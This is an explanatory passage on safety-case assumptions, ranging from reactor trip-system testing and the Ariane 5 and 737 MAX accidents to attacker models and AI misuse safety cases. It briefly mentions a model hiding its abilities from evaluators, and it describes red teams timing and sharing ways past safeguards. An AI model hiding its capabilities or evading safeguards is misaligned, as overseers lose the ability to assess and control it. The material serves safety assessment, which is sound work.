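A system that failed on 39% of class 3 demands would still pass six tests in a row 5% of the time, since 0.61⁶ is about 0.05, so six passes cannot rule out a pfd of 39% for that class. A pfd that high could add no more than 0.0008 to the overall pfd when class 3 made up 0.2% of demands, but it can add 0.040 when class 3 makes up 10.2%.

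Dividing the 3,000 tests by the scale factor of 51 gives about 59, the size of the largest sample with the new proportions that the testers could pick from their results. That sample would include all six tests of class 3, and the other 2,941 tests would no longer improve the bound.

After 4,600 tests of the trip system without a failure, the bound at 99% confidence is 0.001. The assessor's guess of 0.02 is twenty times that, so it allows for any class of demand to be up to twenty times as common in service as in the tests. If the assessor thinks some class could be fifty times as common, 0.02 is too low.

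### Extra tests of rare classes

In the five-class example, the operator can prevent the 40-fold rise by running 300 more tests of class 3, which increases the total by 10%. Class 3 then has 306 tests, and even if it makes up 10.2% of demands, its ratio of frequency to tests is back to one in 3,000, so the bound stays at 0.001.

Few extra tests are needed because the bound depends on the number of tests in the weakest class. Adding 300 tests is a 51-fold increase for class 3 but would increase the tests of class 5 by only a fifth. The extra tests improve the bound only if the original profile turns out to be wrong.

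This covers a rise in class 3 only. If class 1 gained the ten percentage points instead, its 234 tests would have to cover 17.8% of the demands, and the bound would rise to a little over 0.0022. To keep the bound at 0.001 whichever class gains up to ten points, the operator needs 300 extra tests in each of the five classes, or 1,500 in total.

Bishop and Povyakalo also suggest setting a minimum number of tests for each class. With 50 very rare classes and a minimum of five tests in each, the operator would run at most 250 tests on top of the 4,600 needed for 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is no more than 0.001. A class with five tests could then make up as much as 0.11% of demands before the bound began to rise. An untested class has no such margin, because the system might fail on every demand in it.

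A minimum number of tests for each class also guards against bad luck in sampling. If testers draw 3,000 demands at random, a class that makes up 0.2% of demands will supply six on average, but could easily supply three or nine. Littlewood and Strigini advise fixing the number of tests in advance for any narrow range of conditions in which the software behaves very differently.

An operator who knows less about the profile has to run many more tests. Suppose there are five classes of demand, and the operator knows only that no class will exceed half of all demands. A bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence then takes about 1,500 tests in each class, or 7,500 altogether. An operator who knew nothing about the frequencies would have to test every class as if it were the only one, which takes 15,000 tests. At Sizewell B's five minutes per test, that is 52 days of continuous running, compared with about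 ten days for the original 3,000.

All these calculations allow the frequencies of the classes to change but assume that the demands within each class stay the same. If every simulated valve leak was small, simulating 300 more small leaks gives the operator no information about large ones. The calculations also assume that someone has listed every class. In two well-known failures, investigators found that the test conditions had been wrong within a class the engineers had already considered.

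### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course less than 40 seconds into its launch sequence, broke up and exploded. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to a single number in software reused from Ariane 4.

The software was part of the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. One of its functions aligned the sensors before lift-off. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this function, but its builders kept it so that the two systems would remain alike.

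The function calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold a number above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might be too large to convert, but they protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

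The horizontal value stayed within its limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value became too large. The inertial unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any error of this kind. The backup unit ran identical software and had stopped for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

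In the weighted average, a launch of either rocket counts as the same class of demand on the software. For this fault, the pfd for that class was practically zero on Ariane 4's flight path and practically one on Ariane 5's. No number of additional successful Ariane 4 flights would have revealed the fault.

The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the inertial system's specification. The supplier tested the unit rigorously against environmental conditions, some of them harsher than Ariane 5 would produce, but never with the new trajectory. Lions and the other board members concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. Simulations of the whole flight could also have exposed it, but in 1992 the engineers had decided to use software models instead of the real inertial units, partly because they considered the units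 already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

The board recommended putting trajectory data into specifications and test requirements. It also told the project to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive. The engineers had discussed and agreed on the decision about the three variables, but the code contained no reference to their reasons, so an outside reviewer would have had trouble finding the assumption.

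### The Boeing 737 MAX

People who operate a system are part of its environment too, and a safety case that relies on them has to make assumptions about how they will react. A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed shortly after take-off in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX 8 crashed shortly after take-off in March 2019, killing 157. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations and reviewed Boeing's safety assessment. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), focuses on what Boeing had assumed about pilots.

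The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier models, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added a function called MCAS that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It operated in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when a sensor reading of the angle of attack (the angle at which the aircraft meets the air) passed a threshold. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. On both flights that crashed, one sensor gave readings that were far too high.

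Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not, and rated this hazard "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the requirements were for the design, the procedures and the training. Boeing based it on the assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the problem, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, and would follow the procedure they had memorised. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions.

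Boeing also tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. But the engineers did not simulate the false sensor reading that could set off MCAS. In a real aircraft, that reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Crews in service therefore had several warnings at once and had to work out which procedure came first, whereas the test crews had one clear problem.

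The NTSB compared Boeing's assumptions with the two accident flights and with the Lion Air flight immediately before the first accident, on which the same aircraft had the same fault. The crew of that earlier flight countered several nose-down movements before switching off the stabiliser's motor. They switched the motor back on, found the problem returned, switched it off again and landed safely. On the next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 movements in six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight data suggest that they later switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

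None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, though three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would respond in time. The NTSB was also working from preliminary information, and it recognised that training and previous experience affect how pilots react. The simulator tests were evidence about how pilots handle a moving stabiliser on its own, but the safety assessment needed evidence about how they handle one during a sensor failure.

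The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Among other things, it asked that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure and that the FAA develop better methods for validating assumptions about pilots. The FAA and industry had already said in a joint study in 2002 that the existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

In 2020, Congress added requirements by law for documenting safety assessments and evaluating human factors. The 737 MAX 10, which the FAA certified in October 2026, is the first airliner certified under the full requirements, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). The manufacturers' association GAMA has published a method for predicting crew errors and, in December 2025, a guide to choosing representative pilots for certification tests. The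 guide addresses another sampling problem, since a test crew may differ from the crews who will fly the aircraft.

### Measuring whether test scenarios resemble real driving

Developers of self-driving cars test them on large sets of scenarios, each a combination of conditions such as weather, road type and traffic. To find out whether a set resembles real driving, researchers often calculate a distance between two lists of frequencies. One simple measure is the total variation distance. If a condition makes up a share *t*ᵢ of the test scenarios and *r*ᵢ of real driving, then

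distance = ½ × (|*t*₁ − *r*₁| + |*t*₂ − *r*₂| + … + |*t*ₘ − *r*ₘ|)

The distance is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two lists have no conditions in common. A distance of 0.05 means that the total frequency of any group of conditions differs by at most five percentage points between the tests and the road.

The frequencies of conditions on the road are themselves uncertain, but earlier methods mostly treated a sample of real driving as exact. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, start from a prior belief about how often each condition occurs, update it with observations, and allow for doubt about how much weight the prior deserves. The result is a range of distances, and a wide range means the developer should collect more data.

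They illustrate the method with 1,600 artificial scenarios. Each scenario combines five conditions with two options each, such as day or night and highway or urban road, which gives 32 categories. They deliberately included more bad weather, night driving and other difficult conditions than they expected on real roads. The distance was still between 0.001 and 0.005, and they describe the set as highly representative.

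That result does not show a good match, because Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the counts from the test scenarios themselves to estimate real driving. They give the prior opinion a weight of between 5 and 20 observations, against 1,600 from the scenarios, so the estimate is almost a copy of the test set. Even if the test set had nothing in common with the prior opinion, the distance could not exceed 20/1,620, or about 0.012. The method needs separate observations from real roads to be informative. They acknowledge that test scenarios and estimates of real driving often come from the same limited data, which can hide shared biases, and leave this problem to future work.

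More realistic descriptions of driving also need far more data. With 20 conditions instead of five, and two possible values for each, there are over a million categories, and most would contain no observations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues expect practical versions to model only the most relevant connections between conditions, so someone has to judge which ones are relevant.

Even an accurate distance is a poor guide to how far a mismatch could raise the pfd, because the distance adds up differences between frequencies, while the bound depends on their largest ratio. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, moving ten percentage points from class 5 to class 3 gives a distance of 0.1 and raises the bound 40-fold. Moving them from class 5 to class 4 gives the same distance but raises the bound only 1.4-fold, because class 4 already has 720 tests.

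The two measures can favour opposite decisions. Adding 300 tests of class 3 protects the operator against a change in the profile but moves the test set about 0.09 away from the expected profile, so a developer who tried to minimise the distance would remove those tests. It is better to oversample the rare and dangerous conditions, record the results for each class separately, and weight the average by the real frequencies.

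Methods of this kind are fairly new for systems that learn from data. When Dong, Huang and colleagues wrote *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), they knew of only two recent works that explicitly accounted for the usage profile when testing machine-learning components.

### Systems that change their own profile

A system can itself change the demands it will meet, so a usage profile that engineers measured accurately before installation may be wrong afterwards.

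In a control system, each output affects the next input. If a new controller runs a plant more efficiently than the old one, temperatures and pressures will follow different paths, and the readings recorded under the old controller will no longer be typical. A simulator is worth using even when plenty of recordings exist because, unlike a recording, it can react to what the new software does. MCAS and the pilots formed such a loop. Each time MCAS moved the nose down, the pilots responded by trimming it up again, and five seconds later MCAS responded to the same false reading.

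Users also change their habits. Littlewood and Strigini note that adding a feature to a program can change how often people use the existing ones. A change to a minor function may therefore increase demands on a safety function, even if nobody has altered the safety code. For this reason, they say it may sometimes be necessary to treat software as new after any change, however small, and estimate its usage profile again. They add that a modular design with clear boundaries between parts makes this problem easier to control. The problem is much harder to control in general-purpose AI models, whose users keep finding new uses for them.

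A safety system that works well can change how it is used. Suppose the operators come to trust the trip system and run the reactor closer to its limits, so that demands rise from one a year to three. With a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001, expected failures rise from one to three per thousand years, although the claim about the pfd is still true. If the extra demands are mostly ones the system handles badly, the pfd rises too.

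An operator who has kept the test results for each class can respond to such a change without starting again. If the system and the demands within each class are the same as before, the old tests still count, and only the weights given to the classes need to change. Suppose 230 of the 4,600 tests (5%) involved leaking valves, and plant records now show that leaking valves make up 20% of demands. At 99% confidence, the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.004. To bring it back to 0.001, the operator has to run 690 more tests with leaking valves, which would take about two and a half days at the speed of the Sizewell B tests.

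## The threat environment: assumptions about attackers

If attackers learn which demands a system handles badly, they can produce those demands on purpose, and the measured usage profile no longer applies. By contrast, when plant records show that leaking valves have become more common, the operator can reweight the old test results, because valves don't leak in response to what the operator has tested.

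Nobody can estimate the frequency of attacks the way engineers estimate the frequency of storms, because attackers respond to defences. A coastal engineer can count the storms of the past century and estimate how often the sea will rise above a given height. That estimate still holds after a higher sea wall is built, because the wall does not affect the weather. An attacker looks for a gap in the defences and tries somewhere else if the engineer closes it. Attackers also share methods, so one person's discovery can lead to thousands of attacks.

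Attackers' tools also improve. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that AI was making sophisticated hacking cheaper and easier to obtain, and that organisations had only months to prepare. A hospital can count common attacks, such as the fraudulent emails it receives each week, but that count is weak evidence about an attack that somebody designs for that hospital next year.

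### A defence that attackers can study

Suppose the operator of the trip system wants to stop outsiders from changing its sensor settings through the plant's computer network. Security testers try three routes, in the proportions other plants have recorded in past incidents. The numbers are invented.

| Route | Share of test attacks | Attacks that succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen password | 70% | 0.1% |
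| Infected laptop | 25% | 1% |
| Supplier's maintenance connection | 5% | 20% |
| All routes | 100% | 1.3% |

The operator might report that the defences stop almost 99% of attacks. But an attacker who discovers the weak maintenance connection will use it every time and succeed on 20% of attempts. In five independent attempts, the attacker has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

If the operator then repairs the connection so that only 0.1% of attacks through it succeed, the same mix of test attacks succeeds 0.3% of the time on average. But attackers will switch to infected laptops, where they still succeed 1% of the time. Better password protection would have made no difference to them before or after the repair.

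For accidents, the overall chance of failure is an average over the kinds of demand. Attackers push it towards the highest value in the table. Testing every route thoroughly helps, but an attacker can also choose the worst case within a route. A pattern of sensor readings that always defeats the trip system might make up one in a million ordinary demands. It would then add only 0.000001 to the pfd, and 4,600 random tests would have less than a 0.5% chance of including it.

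Random testing is therefore a poor way to find such weaknesses. Companies hire a "red team" to try to defeat a system as an attacker would. If the red team finds nothing, that is evidence about attackers with similar skill, time and equipment, so the safety case has to specify which attackers it covers.

### What the assumption has to specify

The assumption "Nobody will tamper with the sensor settings" is too vague to test. A testable version might read: "Until the end of 2027, anyone who tries to change the settings will be an outsider working alone, with ordinary computing skills, at most $50,000 and three months to spend, and no access to the control room or the supplier's program code." A reviewer can disagree with any part of that sentence, and a red team can imitate the person it describes.

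Assumptions about an attacker's access, money and patience can each change the result. Someone with access to the control room may not need to break into the network at all, and someone with money can buy an attack method instead of discovering one. A patient attacker can try more times. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 5% after five attempts and more than 99% after 500.

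The end date is there because attackers' skills and tools change. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a checklist of doubts to consider, including doubts about insiders, organised criminals, persistent attackers with little skill, and sophisticated attackers with AI tools that nobody else knows about. The last of these is hard to put a date on because the assessor would have to forecast tools that the attackers are hiding.

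### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators faced this problem long before AI developers did. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has specified a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defend against "with high assurance". The description does not include a probability that such attackers will appear.

The government's online text of the rule, eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed and who know which equipment to look for. They may come in several groups through several entrances, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and have help from inside the plant. The rule also covers vehicle bombs on land and water. For computer attacks, the public text says only "a cyber attack" and does not describe the attacker's skill or resources.

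The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), which explains the last major revision, describes a composite adversary "against which private security forces should reasonably have to defend". That wording combines a judgement about what attackers can do with a judgement about how to divide defence between a company and the government.

The great advantage of specifying an attacking force is that guards can show whether they are able to repel it, whereas nobody knows how often terrorists will attack a reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes the mock attacks that US plants must undergo at least once every three years. The operator also knows in advance what to build and whom to train. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021)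 is a guide for countries that want to develop threat descriptions of this kind.

But a successful defence against the specified adversary shows only that the plant is secure if nobody stronger attacks. By the law of total probability, the overall risk of sabotage also depends on the chance that someone stronger attacks and the likely result. The design basis threat supplies neither, so an analyst cannot add the risk of sabotage to the risk from pump failures and earthquakes.

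The choice of adversary is also open to dispute. Several people who commented on the 2007 rule objected that plants did not have to prepare for 19 attackers, the number in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NRC replied that one official report had described the attacks as four separate hijackings, while the FBI had counted them as a single act by four coordinated teams. The NRC said it had considered both views in a statistical analysis of the size of the attacking force. The number it chose is secret, as are the exact weapons and the size of the vehicle bombs. Secrecy keeps this information from attackers, but it also prevents outside experts from checking whether the assumption is reasonable.

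The rule leaves out attacks from the air. A citizens' group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, had asked for shields to protect plants from the impact of a jumbo jet. When the commission proposed the rule, it considered stronger airport and airline security the best protection. A plant's defences therefore depend on an assumption about security at airports, which the plant's operator doesn't run and whose security it can't test.

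### Arguing that an AI model lacks the ability

A developer of a general-purpose AI model has to consider attackers who would use the model against someone else. The simplest safety argument is an "inability" argument, which concludes that the model could not significantly help attackers even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) developed such an argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*.

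The developer first lists combinations of attacker, method and target, such as a person with some technical knowledge but no security expertise who wants to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Evaluators then choose test tasks that require the same skills and measure how well people at different skill levels perform. If the model cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up, the developer concludes that this combination poses no unacceptable risk.

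Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the "easiest" combinations, which need the least sophisticated abilities. If the model cannot help with those, they consider it unlikely to be a serious concern in the others. This shortcut works only if tasks that are harder for people are also harder for the model. It also focuses on skill, and they acknowledge that a fuller analysis should consider whether AI lets attackers operate at a larger scale or attack more often.

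The argument also includes a forecast of attackers' tools. After release, attackers can connect the model to other software or train it further, so evaluators have to elicit as much capability from it as any attacker will. Some attackers will keep their improvements secret, and a government might have a private collection of software weaknesses to train the model on. Goemans and colleagues propose setting the maximum acceptable score low enough to leave a margin for later improvement. The size of that margin should depend on how much attackers' tools will improve.

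Evaluators cannot test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on the developer to monitor for new attacks, revise the safety case and, if necessary, take the model offline. Feakins and colleagues criticise this part because it cites evidence for the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Developers also cannot withdraw a model that anyone can download, since copies will remain in circulation.

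Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the probability that each of the template's eight recorded doubts would prove justified. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. In place of human experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. They ran the procedure ten times and averaged the results.

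| Doubt about the inability argument | Estimated probability that it is justified |
| --- | --- |
| Attackers have better private data than the evaluators | 73% |
| New attacks cause harm faster than monitoring can catch them | 71% |
| Serious methods of attack remain secret | 69% |
| Combined test scores miss real abilities | 68% |
| Developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down | 67% |
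| Evaluators under pressure choose tasks that the model does badly | 66% |
| Evaluators cannot see all the improvements that others make to the model | 62% |
| The model hides its abilities even when evaluators train it further | 19% |

If these figures were right, there would be at most a 27% chance that none of the doubts is justified, because the doubt about private data alone has a probability of 73%. If the doubts were also independent, the chance would be about one in 3,700. The estimates describe the template before a developer has addressed its weaknesses, and Barrett and colleagues expect further work to remove or reduce most of them. The low probability therefore doesn't mean that the model is almost certainly dangerous.

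The figures are weak evidence. The ten runs gave similar answers, but repeating a procedure cannot reveal an error that every run shares, and 50 copies of one model have the same knowledge and gaps. On 100 earlier forecasting questions, the method was better calibrated than human forecasters on the website Metaculus but gave less extreme probabilities, which may help explain why seven of the eight answers fall between 62% and 73%. Many of its largest disagreements with the human forecasters concerned events that, like attacks, depend on strategic decisions and fast-changing information.

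Barrett and colleagues' arithmetic is more reliable. They used the template to build a hypothetical case in which the developer claims it can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within a week. The argument for this claim has seven parts, so 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each. One part is that monitoring will detect every new kind of attack within a day. Barrett and colleagues thought doubt about this part would probably remain, since attackers try to avoid detection and have sometimes exploited weaknesses for long periods without being noticed.

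Elsewhere in the same hypothetical case, the developer argues that no new kind of cyberattack has ever caused more than $1 billion of damage in the week after its detection, and that an AI-enabled one will not either. This assumes that future attackers with better tools will do no more damage than past attackers did.

Barrett and colleagues also describe a problem that better estimates would not solve. A developer who cannot be sure of detecting new attacks should assess the remaining risk before accepting it, but has little to base the assessment on because the attacks are unknown. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more effort into making society resilient to attacks that get through.

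An inability argument also stops working once the model can help attackers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls for explicit protective measures from then on. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would have its most powerful cyber capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A safety case for such a model has to argue that attackers cannot access its dangerous capabilities.

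### A novice with $30,000

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows what that argument might look like for a hypothetical AI assistant. The attacker is a novice who works alone, with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

The developer first asks experts how many attempts to expect each year, how long attackers will persist, how much harm a success would do, and how the chance of success grows with time. A red team then measures how long it takes to get harmful answers past the safeguards. The developer adds this time to the attacker's work and recalculates the chance of success. In simplified form,

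expected harm per year = attempts per year × average chance of success × harm per success

The risk the assistant adds is the difference between the results with and without it. In an invented example, experts expect 20 attempts a year. An attempt has a 1% chance of success without the assistant, 5% with an unprotected assistant and 1.5% with a protected one, because evading the safeguards takes up much of the attacker's time. The expected number of successes is 0.2 a year without the assistant and 0.3 with the protected one, so the protected assistant adds 0.1 a year.

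Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. If news of the assistant's abilities attracted more people and attempts rose from 20 to 60, the expected number of successes would be 0.9 a year. The assistant would account for 0.7 of these, seven times as many as before, even though the safeguards were equally strong. A cautious developer would have to use the higher number of attempts from the start, which again requires forecasting how attackers will respond.

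They also assume that each attempt is independent. Dependence between attempts does not by itself change the expected harm, because the expected harms of individual attempts can be added whether or not the attempts are independent. But if one person finds a way around the safeguards and shares it, everyone else's chance of success rises. In the example, a method that removed all the protection would raise the expected successes to 1.0 a year, even with no new attackers.

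The red team keeps working after release and looks for methods of bypassing the safeguards that other people have published or offered for sale. If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer commits to correcting the problem within a month, by restricting access if necessary. In a simulation with example values, a month was fast enough, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans and the risk took three months to pass the limit after the safeguards suddenly failed. But the simulation assumes that the release of a method does not attract more attempts, and the argument would fail for any harm that attackers could cause within a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

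The red team consists of specialists who are more skilled than the average novice, have at least the same resources and earn more when they succeed. This is a sensible way to make the test harder than reality, provided that the model behaves the same in the test as in service. The other statements about attackers rest mostly on "expert assessment". One of them is that the assistant could raise the risk above the limit only by helping novices along one particular route, a claim that excludes experts, well-funded groups and governments. The developer also assumes that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. A thief who copied the model could run it without the safeguards, so the case also depends on the company's own security.

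### Weaknesses in cryptography

Many safety cases depend on assumptions about attackers that people rarely question. For example, a trip system might accept a software update only if it carries the supplier's digital signature. The operator then assumes that nobody can forge that signature. Cryptographers have had good reasons to believe such assumptions, because many experts have spent years trying to break the algorithms and failed.

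Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

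The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. Even so, they brought forward their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. An engineer who wrote "this algorithm has no serious weakness" about one of the affected algorithms would have been wrong from the start. The claim "no attacker knows how to exploit a weakness in this algorithm" may have been true then and may still be true, but it could become false at any time. The operator of the trip system cannot tell whether its own signatures are at risk, because the announcement does not name the algorithms.

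Earlier in 2026 an executive order had already brought forward the US federal deadline for changing to post-quantum cryptography from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. British guidance still gives large organisations until 2035, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* notes.

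The right date also depends on what the cryptography protects. For signatures, it is enough to replace the scheme before anyone can forge one. But CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten encryption* reports a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they have the means. If a plant sends a security plan that must stay secret for 20 years, the encryption has to resist attackers for all 20, because changing the algorithm later will not protect copies already taken.

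### Assumptions with an end date

An assessor can still defend assumptions about attackers without predicting what attackers will be able to do for the whole life of a system. A claim about the next six months is much easier to defend, provided somebody reviews it before it expires, or sooner if there is news of a relevant change. The NRC has reviewed threats with intelligence and law-enforcement agencies since 1979, and it can update the secret details of the adversary it assumes without rewriting the rule. Clymer and colleagues likewise treat a safety case as a continuing process that has to keep up with changes in the threat environment.

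Confidence in an assumption about attackers can depend heavily on the date. Suppose an assessor is sure that attackers cannot defeat a safeguard today, but thinks there is a 20% chance each year that they will gain the ability. Confidence in the assumption falls to 80% after one year and 33% after five. An assessor who wants about 95% confidence throughout can make the assumption for only three months at a time.

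Reviews help only if the operator can discover a change and respond before it causes harm. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the developer needs one month to do this and has three. An annual review would be too slow, because a change just after one review could go unnoticed for almost a year. In the cryptography case, the people who discovered the problem reported it, but replacing the affected systems can take years. The US advisory therefore stresses that the ability to replace cryptography matters as much as its strength, according to The Free Press Journal.

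A review also has to be able to detect changes in attackers' abilities. Reviewers who only look for reports of successful attacks will miss a new method that an attacker keeps secret, so their confidence should continue to fall from 95% despite the review. To justify raising it again, they would need evidence about attackers' current abilities, such as the results of a new attempt by a red team with the latest tools.

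## How scenarios are excluded as having negligible probability

An assessor can renew an assumption about attackers every few months, but a decision to leave out a scenario tends to last much longer, because nobody has much reason to look at the scenario again. In "screening", analysts estimate a scenario's probability and drop it if the probability is below a threshold, but many exclusions involve no numerical estimate.

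### Grounds for leaving a scenario out

The strongest reason to exclude a scenario is that it is physically impossible. If a pool for storing used nuclear fuel has no pipe attached below the top of the fuel, a broken pipe cannot drain the pool far enough to expose the fuel. This argument assumes that the builders followed the drawings and that nobody has added a pipe since. It also covers only pipes, so the analyst still has to consider a crack in the floor, or water boiling away after the cooling stops. The engineers who left three Ariane variables unprotected relied on physical limits and large margins, but for one of those variables the limit no longer applied on the new rocket.

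Analysts leave out other scenarios because nobody has seen them happen. This assumes that the record is long, that people would have noted the event, and that conditions have not changed. Even a good record proves little about rare events. A century without a serious flood shows with 95% confidence only that such floods happen less often than about once in 33 years. A record would have to cover about 30 million years to support a figure of one in ten million a year in this way.

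Engineers reach much smaller probabilities by multiplying. If each of three sensors fails on one flight in a thousand, all three should fail together on one flight in a billion, provided that the failures are independent. Anything that affects all three at once makes the calculation invalid. Rushby recounts that in 2009 ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured airspeed on Air France flight 447, and the aircraft lost its airspeed data. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the main US guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, defines a "single failure" to include any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. A manufacturer who has not ruled out a common cause must therefore treat the loss of all three sensors as one failure.

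When there are no records and no component probabilities to multiply, analysts ask experts. This assumes that experts can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-hundred-million chance, although hardly anyone has experience of either. The 12 experts in the experiment described earlier disagreed widely even about a pfd of around one in a hundred, which is far easier to judge than the probabilities that matter for screening.

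An operator may also exclude a situation because a rule forbids it. This works only if people obey the rule, or a lock or interlock enforces it. If staff break the rule one time in a thousand, it makes the situation only a thousand times rarer. Aircraft certification relies heavily on rules of this kind. The FAA wants convincing evidence that a catastrophic failure will not occur in an aircraft built to the approved design and operated and maintained by approved procedures. But it also lists tolerance of foreseeable human errors among the principles of safe design.

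Some rules allow a scenario to be left out of the analysis but neither prevent it nor establish how likely it is. For example, aircraft makers need to consider turbulence, lightning and other external conditions only up to the severity that certification standards and precedent have established, although an aircraft could encounter worse conditions.

### The thresholds regulators use

| Field | Regulator's term | Number | What the number applies to |
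| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil aircraft | "Extremely improbable" | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | Each failure condition that would kill two or more people |
| Hazards near US nuclear plants | Below the level of a "design basis event" | About 10⁻⁷ a year | Each type of accident that could cause a large radiation dose off site |
| Severe accidents at nuclear plants, international standard | "Practically eliminated" | None | Conditions that could lead to an early or large release |
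| Proposed US waste repository at Yucca Mountain | "Very unlikely" | 10⁻⁸ a year | Each feature, event or process |

An extremely improbable aircraft failure is one "not anticipated to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes" of a type. The FAA began attaching numbers to such terms in 1982, when aircraft were acquiring more systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The limit for an extremely improbable failure is "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, which the FAA takes to include results up to 3 × 10⁻⁹.

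The FAA requires designers to assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and to show that the aircraft would survive. It makes exceptions for failures that would be catastrophic only in extremely remote conditions, and for failures so physically implausible that nobody expects them ever to happen. For combinations of failures, it generally considers a numerical analysis insufficient by itself because the inputs are too uncertain. It does not ask for probabilities where it sees no way to define the scenarios. Evacuations, for example, vary too much to define, so escape slides and emergency lighting must meet specific design or reliability requirements instead.

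When data are poor on a hazard near a US nuclear plant, such as an explosion at a chemical works, the NRC's review plan lets reviewers accept an estimated probability of about 10⁻⁶ a year, provided there are good reasons to think the real figure is lower.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accepts the same two grounds for practical elimination as the British draft quoted earlier: the accident is physically impossible, or there is high confidence that it is extremely unlikely. Joint Project's *Non Paper Espoo Guidance* (2023), a discussion document on nuclear safety and cross-border consultation, includes a further condition that no one may claim practical elimination solely because an accident falls below a general probability cut-off.

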